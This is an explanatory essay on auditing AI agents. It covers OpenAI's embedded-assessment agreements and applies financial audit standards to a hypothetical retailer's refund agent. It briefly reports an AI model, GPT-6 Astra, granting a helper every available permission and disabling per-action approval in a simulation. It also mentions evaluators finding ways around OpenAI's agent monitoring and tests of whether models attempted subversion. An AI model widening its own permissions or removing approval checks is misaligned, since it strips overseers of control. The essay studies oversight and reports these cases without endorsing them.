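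On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The details differ by assessor.

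**Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are testing versions of the four claims about subversion. They can see training results with the model's reasoning and rewards, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports.

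METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than what METR had proposed, according to the newsletter thezvi, which reproduces much of OpenAI's text. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.

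**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Under the terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can see at least one internal-only model, many transcripts, and documents containing arguments for a model's safety. Transluce can publish results about released models but not internal-only ones. A longer assessment should follow in early 2027.

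Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models and will analyse OpenAI's models during training. thezvi quotes OpenAI as describing its own researchers as the main audience, and thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may find important problems, but its job is closer to helping OpenAI build models than to reporting on them for outsiders.

Apollo's terms are most restrictive on contact with staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

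Apollo also may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the refund case, a supervisor might mention that the weekend team shares one login. Under Apollo's rule, the auditor could report this only after finding it in the sign-in records or getting the retailer to confirm it in writing. Requiring proof is sensible, since the supervisor may be wrong and auditors should seek support for what people tell them anyway. But the company decides whether to attest, and it often also controls the records the auditor would need to establish the fact independently. As a partial remedy, if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

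Apollo and Transluce accept redactions of confidential information, but they can tell readers when the redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's findings unredacted.

These terms are much better than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces contract excerpts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing. The excerpts defined confidential information to include the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract, so assessors could not freely describe the conditions they worked under. In a pilot in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found ways around OpenAI's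 monitoring of its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

The November terms look worse compared with what OpenAI had promised. On September 12, after Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI presented its agreements as support for its White House Accord commitments and, according to thezvi, did not mention Altman's pledge.

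Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, so the agreements do not meet the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Auditors learn a lot from such messages. For example, a refund supervisor might write that the approval screen was down all morning, a fact that might never be recorded in the official log.

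Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses whom they may interview. thezvi objected that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For anyone who wants an audit, this second objection may be more important.

OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators had six days on site. The ostensible reason for the firings, according to thezvi, was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he watched outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.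 Another, Tomek Korbak, called the September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". They have an obvious grievance, but Korbak was the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators, so he knows how such access works. The firings may also make other employees more cautious with outsiders, whatever the reasons for them.

OpenAI replied to Boise State Public Radio that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

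That last point has some merit, since an auditor does not need to see everything to test a narrow claim. Transluce can probably judge the quality of a set of tests without reading Slack. The point is much weaker for Apollo, whose claim that models never attempted subversion during internal use covers the whole company. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the work as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Whoever is right, the two sides now interpret their signed agreement differently. A precise list of the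 models, periods and systems covered should prevent such disputes.

Anthropic made its pledge first and has some record of giving outsiders access. It took part in METR's assessment, and one of its staff started the red-teaming exercise. In describing how outside evaluators have raised awareness of risks, Boise State Public Radio also mentions a recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development, which prompted concern in the field. But OpenAI's experience is a reason to judge any pledge of employee-level access by the contracts that follow it.

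### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

The audited company usually pays for the audit. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and that payment never depends on the results. It may pay in money, in credits for using its models, or both. A fee that does not depend on results removes the most direct incentive to favour the company, but the auditor may still do so in the hope of being hired again.

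It is reasonable for the company to pay for the computing power an assessor needs to run large tests, but free computing credits need some care. If the assessor can also spend the credits on its other research, it may come to depend on them, and could then lose much more than one contract if it writes a harsh report. A simple solution is for the company to pay only for the computing that the audit uses. The assessor should also ask whether the company can see its tests as they run. In some earlier assessments, OpenAI agreed not to retain the assessor's data.

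Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Someone else has to pay the staff, so this model will not work for the audits that Illinois will require every year, let alone for audits of thousands of retailers. Unpaid auditors also still face the pressure that METR described, which comes from needing the company's cooperation next time.

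The choice of auditor therefore matters at least as much as the fee. OpenAI chose its four assessors. It also has to approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those concerns are legitimate, especially when assessors will see unreleased models. But a company could use the same power to exclude a well-informed critic, so an engagement letter should limit the grounds for refusal and require the company to give written reasons.

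People can also move between auditors and the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that an auditor can't judge the work of recent colleagues or soften a report to please a future employer. California's new law covers the first problem but dropped the rule against taking a job with the company after the audit. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organisation off that organisation's evaluation. Rules about individuals would still not cover a company buying its assessor. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned it down.

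There are several alternatives to letting the company pay and choose:

- Companies and governments could pay into a common fund, the proposal that Anthropic has endorsed. This breaks the link between a lenient report and the next fee only if whoever runs the fund also assigns the auditors.
- Officials could assign auditors while the company still pays, as California's advisers suggested. The auditor then has little reason to please the company, but a good deal depends on how well the officials choose.
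- The reader could pay. An insurer that hires the retailer's auditor wants to know about the 60 refunds. It may also like a harsh report, which would support a higher premium.
- Donors could pay, which suits research groups and early pilots but probably not routine audits.

Brundage and colleagues also propose checking the auditors. They want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of audit quality, and a nonprofit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. These checks could help even where the audited company still pays the auditor, because a lenient auditor would risk its whole business to keep one client.

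The retailer's auditor cannot wait for any of these changes, and has to rely on the letter.

### Terms to settle before the work starts

The letter for the refund audit should cover at least the following.

| Term | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The claim, the period, and the list that defines "every refund" | The auditor tests the 12,000 logged refunds and never looks at the other 60 |
| How to count a refund with no surviving approval record | The retailer argues, once it knows the results, that missing evidence is only a filing error |
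| The level of assurance and the minimum steps | The auditor reports that nothing came to their attention without having asked the processor for its totals |
| Direct access to named systems, and permission to contact the payment processor | The auditor works from extracts that the retailer selected |
| A written record of each access request and the reply, which the auditor may publish | The retailer narrows the work midway and the insurer never finds out |
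| The auditor's right to choose whom to interview, and a rule for using what they learn | The supervisor who knows about the shared login never meets the auditor, or the retailer blocks the finding by refusing to confirm it |
| Permitted grounds for redaction, and the right to disclose redactions that matter | Readers take a trimmed report for a complete one |
| Notice to the agreed readers if either side ends the audit early | The retailer cancels when the questions become awkward |
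| A fixed fee on set dates, with computing paid for this audit only | The auditor softens a finding to secure the last payment or keep free credits |
| A period after the audit with no job offers, other contracts or takeover | The auditor treats the retailer as a future employer or owner |
| Notice of changes to the model, the $500 limit or the approval screen | Readers rely on a conclusion about a system that no longer exists |
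| Delivery of the full report to someone besides the managers responsible for refunds | Those managers file away a bad report |

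## What auditing standards require before an auditor relies on a company's records or staff

Once the retailer gives the auditor access to its systems, the auditor has to decide how far to trust the records in them. Accountants have had written rules on this for decades. The most detailed come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), for companies listed in the United States, and from the IAASB, whose International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) apply in many other countries. Both sets concern financial statements, so neither binds an auditor who reports on refund approvals. ISAE 3000 or the AICPA's attestation standards might bind that auditor, but they cover company records more briefly, so a careful auditor would also borrow from the PCAOB standards and the ISAs.

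### What makes evidence reliable

Under *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, an auditor cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by collecting more of the same kind. If the agent's own software filled in the "approved: yes" field in the retailer's log, an auditor who read that field for all 12,000 refunds would learn little more than one who read it for a hundred.

Quality consists of relevance, meaning how closely the evidence bears on the claim, and reliability. The standard gives four general rules on reliability:

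- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. In the refund case the payment processor is such a source for payments, but not for approvals.
- Information from the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. These include general controls over IT, such as limits on which engineers can edit the approval table. They also include controls inside a particular program, such as a screen that refuses to store an approval unless an employee has signed in.
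- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else. Running a query on the approval system is better than accepting a spreadsheet from the finance manager.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies, or than documents that someone has converted into electronic form. The reliability of a converted document depends on the controls over the conversion.

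The rule on originals doesn't fit agents well, because a transcript never had a paper original. The nearest equivalent is the entry as the software first stored it, and a transcript that the harness has shortened or reformatted is a conversion. Dai and colleagues found that a harness can lose whole replies and still produce a tidy record, so for agents the rule mostly gives auditors another reason to examine controls.

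AS 1105 also ranks methods of gathering evidence. Its example of a test of controls is inspecting records for evidence of authorisation, which is most of what the refund audit involves. Watching employees approve refunds is weaker, since it covers only the time of the visit and people may work differently when an auditor is in the room. Answers from company staff alone can never support a conclusion that a control works. If the finance manager says that no refund above $500 goes out without a sign-off, the auditor still has to test whether that is true.

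### Testing information that the company produced

When an auditor uses information produced by the company, AS 1105 requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of that information, or the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. A log that stores the date of each approval but not the time would not be precise enough to show that an employee approved a same-day refund before the company paid it.

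Testing the information and testing the controls involve quite different work. To test the retailer's log itself, the auditor would compare its entries with sign-in records and payments, and the whole log with the processor's list. To test the controls, the auditor would find out who can delete entries and whether the software can release a payment without writing one. If a log has no outside record to compare it with, the controls may be all the auditor can test.

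When evidence from one source conflicts with evidence from another, as the lists do in the refund case, the auditor must do whatever work is needed to resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. So the auditor cannot just count 60 exceptions and accept the other 12,000 entries. If refunds are missing from the log because an engineer could delete rows, the same engineer could also have added approvals.

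The PCAOB's AS 2810, on evaluating the results of an audit, lists discoveries that an auditor must take into account when reassessing the risk of fraud. Several could easily turn up at the retailer:

- transactions that the company did not record completely or on time
- large unexplained differences between two sets of records
- electronic evidence that is missing although the company's retention policy says it should exist
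- employees with more access to systems than their jobs require
- managers who will not let the auditor test key electronic files or talk to IT staff

These mean the auditor should stop treating the missing 60 as a technical matter for the retailer's engineers to explain. None of them proves fraud, and a badly run logging system could produce most of them.

Financial auditors often fail to apply these rules correctly. Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* reports that PCAOB inspectors saw "significant and consistent rates of deficiencies" both in how auditors evaluated evidence from third parties and in how they tested information from their clients. Those auditors were trained accountants working under a regulator, so auditors who come from AI research, and may never have had to prove that a list was complete, will probably do worse at first.

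### The planned revision of ISA 500

The IAASB's equivalent standard, ISA 500, has similar requirements for company information. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) published a proposed revision for consultation. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a paper from Australia's auditing standards board, summarises the changes. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, whereas now they only have to consider them. The draft lists five attributes of reliability (accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility) and lets the auditor judge which matter for a given test. The auditor would then have to test the company's controls over reliability or perform other procedures.

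Authenticity would get more weight under an IAASB proposal to delete a phrase from its general standard about accepting records and documents as genuine, though auditors would still not have to consider the authenticity of every document. The change would suit agent records, which anyone with the right access can rewrite without leaving a trace. Absence of bias would matter whenever the retailer chose which transcripts to hand over.

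The proposals would also let an auditor, in narrow circumstances, rely on tests of controls alone, without checking any transactions. The risk would have to be below the higher end of the range, and the controls would have to reduce it to an acceptably low level. Copying this change for agents would be risky. A refund agent that pays out money based on strangers' messages would be a poor candidate, even with a well-built approval screen.

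None of this is in force. The IAASB is taking comments until mid-December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standards. They would apply to periods beginning about 18 months after approval, so probably from mid-2029.

### Outside records that pass through the company

The processor's list of 12,060 refunds is outside evidence, but the auditor may well get it from the retailer, which downloads it every month for its own accounts. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the PCAOB's standards previously did not specify what an auditor should do with electronic information that a company had received from outsiders and passed on to the auditor.

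Paragraph .10A of AS 1105 covers information that a company received from an outside source and gave to the auditor. It applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor must also either test whether the company changed the information and evaluate the effect of any changes, or test the company's controls over how it handled the information.

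Suppose the retailer's finance team removes cancelled refunds and test payments from each download before saving it. If a badly written filter also removed the 60 refunds, the log and the processor's list would match at 12,000, and an auditor would take this as strong evidence that the log was complete. Under .10A the auditor would have to ask about the filter. The simplest test would be to download a fresh copy from the processor's website, while a staff member is signed in, and compare it with the saved one. If the refund agent has permission to clean up the downloads, the auditor cannot treat them as independent of the agent.

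The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which speaks for firms that audit public companies, objected that the draft of this paragraph appeared to require auditors who chose to test controls to test both general IT controls and application controls in every case. It wanted auditors to base the amount of testing on their own assessment of the risk. The adopted text calls for those tests "where applicable", but commenters still wanted guidance, and the SEC, the US markets regulator, encouraged the board to provide it.

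The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows an auditor to skip the separate testing after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. To reach that conclusion, the auditor weighs the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information, and the results of certain other procedures, including the inquiry into where the information came from and how it was handled. The PCAOB will not treat the missing tests as a violation in inspections or enforcement. In October 2025, its staff published worked examples, which do not have the force of rules.

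This gives the firms most of what they asked for, and it seems reasonable where an outside record plays a small part in the audit. In the refund audit, however, the processor's list is the main evidence that the log is incomplete, the retailer would benefit if the list matched the log, and anyone can edit a spreadsheet. By the firms' own reasoning about risk, the auditor should test the list.

### Relying on internal auditors

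The retailer may also offer the work of its own internal auditors, employees who check the company's controls and report to its managers and board. The White House Accord leaves open how far an outside auditor can use that work, although its second and third layers depend on it. In financial auditing, the PCAOB's AS 2605 and the IAASB's ISA 610 allow outside auditors to use this work if the internal auditors are competent and objective.

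Under AS 2605, evidence of internal auditors' competence includes their education, experience and certifications, how their managers supervise them, and the quality of their working papers. Internal auditors should be independent of the activities they check, though they are never independent of their employer as an outside auditor is. To judge their objectivity, the outside auditor looks at their position in the company, including whether they report to someone senior enough to act on their findings, whether they have direct access to the board, and whether the board oversees decisions about their employment. The company should also bar them from auditing areas where their relatives hold sensitive jobs, where they recently worked, or where they are about to work.

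If the retailer's internal auditors report to the head of customer service, who also runs the refund agent, they fail the objectivity requirement no matter how good their work is.

How much the outside auditor can rely on the internal work depends on the importance of the matter, the risk of error and the amount of judgement involved. For low-risk items such as prepaid assets, the auditor may decide that no further testing is necessary. If an important matter also carries high risk or needs a lot of judgement, the internal work can never replace the auditor's own tests. In the refund audit, the approvals are the whole subject and the conflicting lists have raised the risk, so the auditor would have to test some approvals directly.

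Even where reliance is allowed, the auditor must test some of the internal auditors' work. Under AS 2605, the auditor can examine some of the same items or similar ones that the internal auditors did not examine, and then compares the results. In the refund case, suppose the internal auditors drew 200 refunds from the log and found an approval for each. An auditor who rechecks 40 of those will probably agree with every finding but learn nothing about the 60 refunds missing from the log, because the internal auditors could not have selected them. To have any chance of finding them, the auditor must choose new items from the processor's list.

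The auditor alone is responsible for the opinion. An outside auditor can sometimes divide responsibility with another accounting firm but can never share it with the client's internal auditors, and must make the important judgements itself. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) would like outside auditors to use its members' work more, but it accepts this, writing in its letter to the PCAOB that "reliance is not delegation" (IIA, 2026).

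In the same letter, the IIA complains that AS 2605 has changed little since the PCAOB adopted it in 2003, while the IAASB revised ISA 610 in 2013. The IIA wants outside auditors to judge internal ones against its own Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025, and to count its certification as a sign of competence. It has an obvious interest in both changes. It also complains that AS 2605 provides no framework for evaluating internal audit evidence that people produced with the help of technology, and this seems right. When the PCAOB asked the public in June 2026 about its priorities for new standards, it did not list the use of internal auditors as a possible one.

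### Internal audit at AI developers

Most large listed companies and banks have an internal audit function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) make the case for one at frontier AI developers in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They saw little evidence that existing assurance covered company-wide governance, organisational controls or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. Outsiders mostly tested particular models. The paper gives design options and reasons to expect benefits, but it does not examine any working audit function.

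The paper divides internal audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. System-level audits examine the controls around the model, such as logging, access and monitoring. Governance-level audits examine decisions about releases and who can override them. The paper predicts that model-level results will go out of date fastest, because attacks and models keep changing, and that governance-level results will last longest.

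For an outside auditor who wants to rely on records, the most useful work by a developer's internal auditors is at the system level. If they have tested whether every agent run leaves a complete log, and whether staff can alter it, the outside auditor can apply AS 2605 to that work almost as written. The tests require ordinary IT auditing skills, so the internal auditors' competence is fairly easy to judge. The conclusions should also stay valid longer than those from a test of the model, though perhaps not for a full year at a company that releases a major model roughly every 110 days, the pace the paper cites.

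Objectivity is harder to establish. A company can staff its internal audit with employees, an outside firm, or both under an internal chief audit executive. Gomez and colleagues argue that the combined arrangement keeps the most sensitive information with employees while preserving independence. In-house teams create less risk of leaks but raise more doubts about independence, which earlier work cited in the paper describes as hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Based on the factors in AS 2605, an auditor could start by checking whether the board or the head of research decides the chief audit executive's pay and dismissal.

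### When the internal reviewer is an AI model

The retailer could use a second AI model, instead of people, to read every large refund and flag the ones without a proper sign-off. The model could cover all 12,000 refunds, which no human team would do, and the retailer might reasonably present it as better than internal audit.

Under AS 2605, a model probably does not count as internal audit, because the standard describes an internal audit function as one or more individuals who perform internal auditing activities. The auditor would then have to treat the model's verdicts as information produced by the company and test their accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, as with any other company report. That seems the right starting point, because it does not assume the model is independent.

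Objectivity still matters because a biased reviewer gives bad information. The standard's factors apply to a model better than one might expect, even though a model has no career or relatives to protect.

| Factor in AS 2605 | What to find out about an AI reviewer |
|---|---|
| Reports to someone senior, with access to the board | Who receives its warnings, and whether the team that runs the refund agent can suppress them |
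| The board oversees hiring and dismissal | Who chooses the model and writes its instructions, and whether anyone replaced it after an unwelcome result |
| No auditing of relatives or of recent work | Whether it is the same model as the refund agent, or another version from the same developer |
| Education, certification and experience | How often it is wrong on refunds with known answers, including forged approvals that the auditor plants |
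| Supervision and good working papers | Whether a person rechecks some of its verdicts, and whether the retailer stores what the model read as well as what it concluded |

The risk in the third row is mostly that the agent and its reviewer make the same mistakes. If the refund agent takes "I'll get back to you on this one" as an approval, a reviewer that uses the same model may well agree. The auditor therefore gains little by rerunning the reviewer on the same refunds, even though that would be the cheapest way to repeat its work. Repeating the work counts as a check only if a person or a different model does it.

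An AI reviewer can also lose objectivity because of what it reads. For example, it may give too much weight to the refund agent's closing note in the transcript, "Manager approved, refund paid". The auditor can test for this by removing the note from a batch of transcripts and checking whether the verdicts change. No comparable test exists for a human internal auditor who is friendly with the head of customer service.

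### When the agent runs on another company's model

The retailer did not build the model behind its agent, and its auditor has no contract with the developer. Financial auditors often face the same difficulty, for example when a client uses an outside payroll firm. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2601*, the outside firm can hire its own auditor to examine its controls once and write a report that the auditors of all its customers can use. ISAE 3402 is the IAASB's standard for such reports, and the AICPA's version is the SOC 1 report. Technology companies more often offer a SOC 2 report, which covers security and related matters such as confidentiality. Gomez and colleagues note that AI developers typically publicise their SOC 2 status on their security web pages.

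AS 2601 excludes firms that only carry out transactions the customer has specifically authorised, such as a bank that processes cheques. That exclusion probably covers the retailer's payment processor, but it may not cover the developer, because the developer's model helps decide which refunds to pay. According to the standard, a customer may be unable to control transactions effectively when an outside firm starts, executes and records them itself. A payment block that the retailer runs itself avoids much of that problem, because the auditor can test the block without knowing much about the model.

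Where the auditor does need a report on the developer, four of its features matter.

One type of report describes the developer's controls on a single date and gives an opinion on their design, so auditors cannot use it as evidence that the controls worked. The other type adds the results of tests over a period, and only this type could support a statement about a year of refunds.

A report may cover only part of the period being audited. One that covers January to June gives no direct evidence about the second half of the year, when the agent would have paid around 6,000 of the large refunds if they came in evenly. Under AS 2601, the shorter the period tested and the longer ago the test, the less weight the auditor can put on it. Standard reports include a warning that later changes may invalidate their conclusions. This warning is nearly a formality for a payroll firm, but if a developer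 replaced the model or its logging in August, the retailer's auditor should consider that the report's conclusions may no longer hold.

The report can leave out subcontractors' controls. The PCAOB's *AI 18*, where "AI" stands for "auditing interpretation", describes two methods, and the outside firm chooses between them. Under the inclusive method, the report covers the subcontractor's controls. Under the carve-out method, it excludes them and includes a statement that it does so. The developer must describe what the subcontractor does but ordinarily need not name it. If the developer stores its customers' transcripts with a cloud company and carves that company out, the report could be entirely favourable yet contain no evidence about the cloud company's controls. To get that evidence, the retailer's auditor would have to contact the cloud company through the developer, ask that the developer's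 auditor perform additional procedures, or visit.

Finally, the report may assume that customers run certain controls themselves. The developer's auditor might conclude that only authorised people can change an agent's permissions, provided that each customer gives every employee a separate login. If the retailer's weekend team shares one login, the conclusion does not hold for the retailer. The retailer's auditor should test each of these assumptions.

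If the developer's auditor finds exceptions that could be relevant to customers' auditors, AI 18 requires its description of the tests to give the number and nature of the exceptions and the size of any sample. If it finds none, it need only state that. It never has to give the size of the population sampled. A reader who learns that a sample of transcripts had no relevant exceptions may therefore not know how many transcripts the auditor tested, or whether they came from a complete list. The retailer's auditor can ask to see the other auditor's working papers and should inquire into that auditor's reputation. As with internal audit, the retailer's auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion.

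### The EU's audits of large online platforms

Most of these rules were developed for financial audits, but the EU has applied similar ideas to software. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover duties such as assessing the risks of the service and explaining how it recommends content. The European Commission set out the method in Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which uses terms from financial auditing such as reasonable assurance and audit risk. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data, and the auditor gives an opinion on each duty that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

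The regime covers the retailer only if it also runs a marketplace of that size. The regime is still the closest legal precedent for auditing an AI agent's conduct, because a recommendation system, like an agent, makes millions of small decisions and changes often. It also has a stricter rule on independence than California's new law. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must commit not to do so for 12 months afterwards.

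The precedent has limits. Platforms' duties to assess and reduce risks are broad, so auditors have to judge whether a platform did enough, and two competent auditors could disagree. The retailer's claim needs much less judgement but depends more on whether a particular log is complete.

### Do rules for financial records work for agents?

Financial auditors and auditors of AI agents both work after the event, from an interested party's records. This similarity is enough to justify applying to agent audits the financial standards' general rules on sources, controls and direct access, because those rules don't depend on what the records are about. Applying the more specific rules needs further justification.

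One reason an auditor can rely on a company's records is that somebody else holds a matching record. AS 1105 ranks outside evidence highest, and many agent actions, such as an agent's reading of a returns policy, have no such evidence. But the standard does not require a counterparty. Companies' books also contain items that no outsider can confirm, such as the stock in a warehouse or an estimate of future losses. Auditors check these by observing, recalculating, or performing the company's procedure again. Recalculation works well for fixed rules, so the auditor can easily check whether the log classified every refund above $500 as large. Observing the agent or rerunning it is much less useful, for the same reasons that the auditor depends on records in the first place. The auditor of an agent therefore has to put more weight on controls than a financial auditor would.

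Relying on a control over time assumes that the process stays the same. A financial auditor who tests an automated control in March can usually rely on it in November if nobody changed the program. AI agents break this assumption because the same request can produce different actions on different days, and the developer may replace the model without the company using the agent doing anything. A payment block that checks for a signed-in approval is ordinary software, as stable as other automated accounting controls. But if an AI model decides whether an approval is good enough, the control's behavior can change along with the model's. The auditor can partly deal with this by asking for a dated list of changes and testing each version separately. Under AS 2810, a company's inability to produce evidence of how it tested program changes is already a warning sign.

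The standards also assume that the auditor can question the people who did the work. AS 1105 defines inquiry as seeking information from knowledgeable persons, and auditors learn a lot from an evasive answer. An agent will also answer questions, but its explanation of a payment it made last March is new text composed from the transcript, if it has access to one. The auditor should treat that explanation as information produced by the company, and as weak evidence. The auditor can still question the employees who approved the payment, which is a practical reason to keep people in the approval process.

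Financial auditors' tolerance for small errors does not apply to a claim about every refund, because a single exception makes the claim false. In an audit of the retailer's annual accounts, the 60 missing refunds would probably be too small to matter, unless they pointed to fraud.

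## What an agent's records must contain

To test the retailer's claim, the auditor needs records that show who approved any given refund and when. Auditing standards don't list the fields an AI agent's log should have, but lists written for corporate security teams are a reasonable start. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* recommends logging the user or agent ID, the model version, times, inputs, the model's reasoning, the systems it used, its outputs, its tool calls and whether each action succeeded, as well as who changed the model and when. The refund auditor also needs two things that list omits, which are the record of each tool call kept by the system that received it and a note of any periods when the log was not working.

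Records of approvals also need more detail than most logs hold. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, times and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems do high-risk work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight.

### One complete record

The table lists the fields for the refund audit, with invented entries for a $640 refund on a washing machine. The last column shows whether each entry is agent-written, system-written or an outside record.

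| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the $640 refund | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Which agent acted, and on which model? | Refund agent 3, settings version 41, developer's model version | System |
| Authority | For whom did it act, and within what limit? | Customer refunds team; may pay up to $500 alone | System |
| Instructions | What had the retailer told it to do? | Refund instructions, version 12, full text | System |
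| Inputs | What information did it have? | Customer's message, two photos of a cracked drum, order lookup, returns policy version 7 | System (stored copies) |
| Reasoning text and closing note | What did the model write about its decision? | "Damage visible, within 30 days, over limit, needs approval"; "Manager approved, refund paid" | Agent |
| Alerts | Did anything look wrong, and who dealt with it? | 10:06, third refund to this customer in a year; Ines Roth checked the other two and closed the alert at 10:12 | System, with Roth's note |
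| Human approval | Who approved what? | Dana Cole, on her own login, approved $640 for this order | System |
| Tool call as requested | What did the agent ask the payment processor to do? | Refund $640.00 to the card used for the order | System (copy of the agent's request) |
| Tool call as received | What did the processor receive and do? | Refunded $640.00 to the same card | Outside |
| Times | Did the approval come before the payment? | Approval 10:14:32, request sent 10:14:40, request received 10:14:41 | System; outside for the last |
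| Changes to settings and permissions | Were the limit and the approval screen in force? | $500 limit and screen unchanged since February 3; name of the engineer who last changed them | System |
| Known gaps | What might be missing? | Log offline from 02:10 to 02:55 that day | System |

The retailer's software wrote most of this record, including the approval. The only entries from outside are the processor's copy of the payment and the time it arrived. The agent's own text is in one row, and the auditor could check this claim without it.

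### Removing one field at a time

If the approval entry is missing, the auditor cannot conclude that anyone approved the refund. The agent's closing note is not a substitute for that entry, so the auditor treats the refund as an exception.

Without the times, the record would show that Cole approved $640 and that $640 left the retailer's account, but not which happened first. The order of events is easy to get wrong even with a full transcript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model checking transcripts misjudged two runs, partly because it was confused about whether approval had come before the agent ran some code.

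The auditor needs both copies of the tool call. If the processor's copy is missing, the auditor knows what the agent asked for but not what happened next, such as whether the processor rejected the request or paid it twice. If the retailer's copy is missing, the auditor knows that the processor paid $640 but not whether the agent or an employee requested it. With both copies, a difference in the amount or the card number would show that something went wrong between the two systems.

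If an agent's records omit the settings version and someone later finds that version 41 sometimes skipped the approval screen, the auditor can't tell which refunds the fault affected. If the authority field is missing, the auditor can see a payment but not whether the agent was allowed to make it without approval.

The history of settings and permissions matters because an agent may be able to change them. In a simulation OpenAI describes, a user asked GPT-6 Astra, a model the company released in September 2026, to set up a helper that would run hourly and fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. If something similar happened at the retailer and nobody logged the change, the auditor would find refunds without approvals and could not tell whether the approval control was off or an employee had forgotten to approve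 them.

Without the alerts, the claim would still hold, because Cole approved the refund before the payment. But the auditor could not tell whether Cole approved it despite a warning, which the insurer would probably want to know. Without the list of gaps, the auditor could still test this refund but would have less idea how many others the log had missed.

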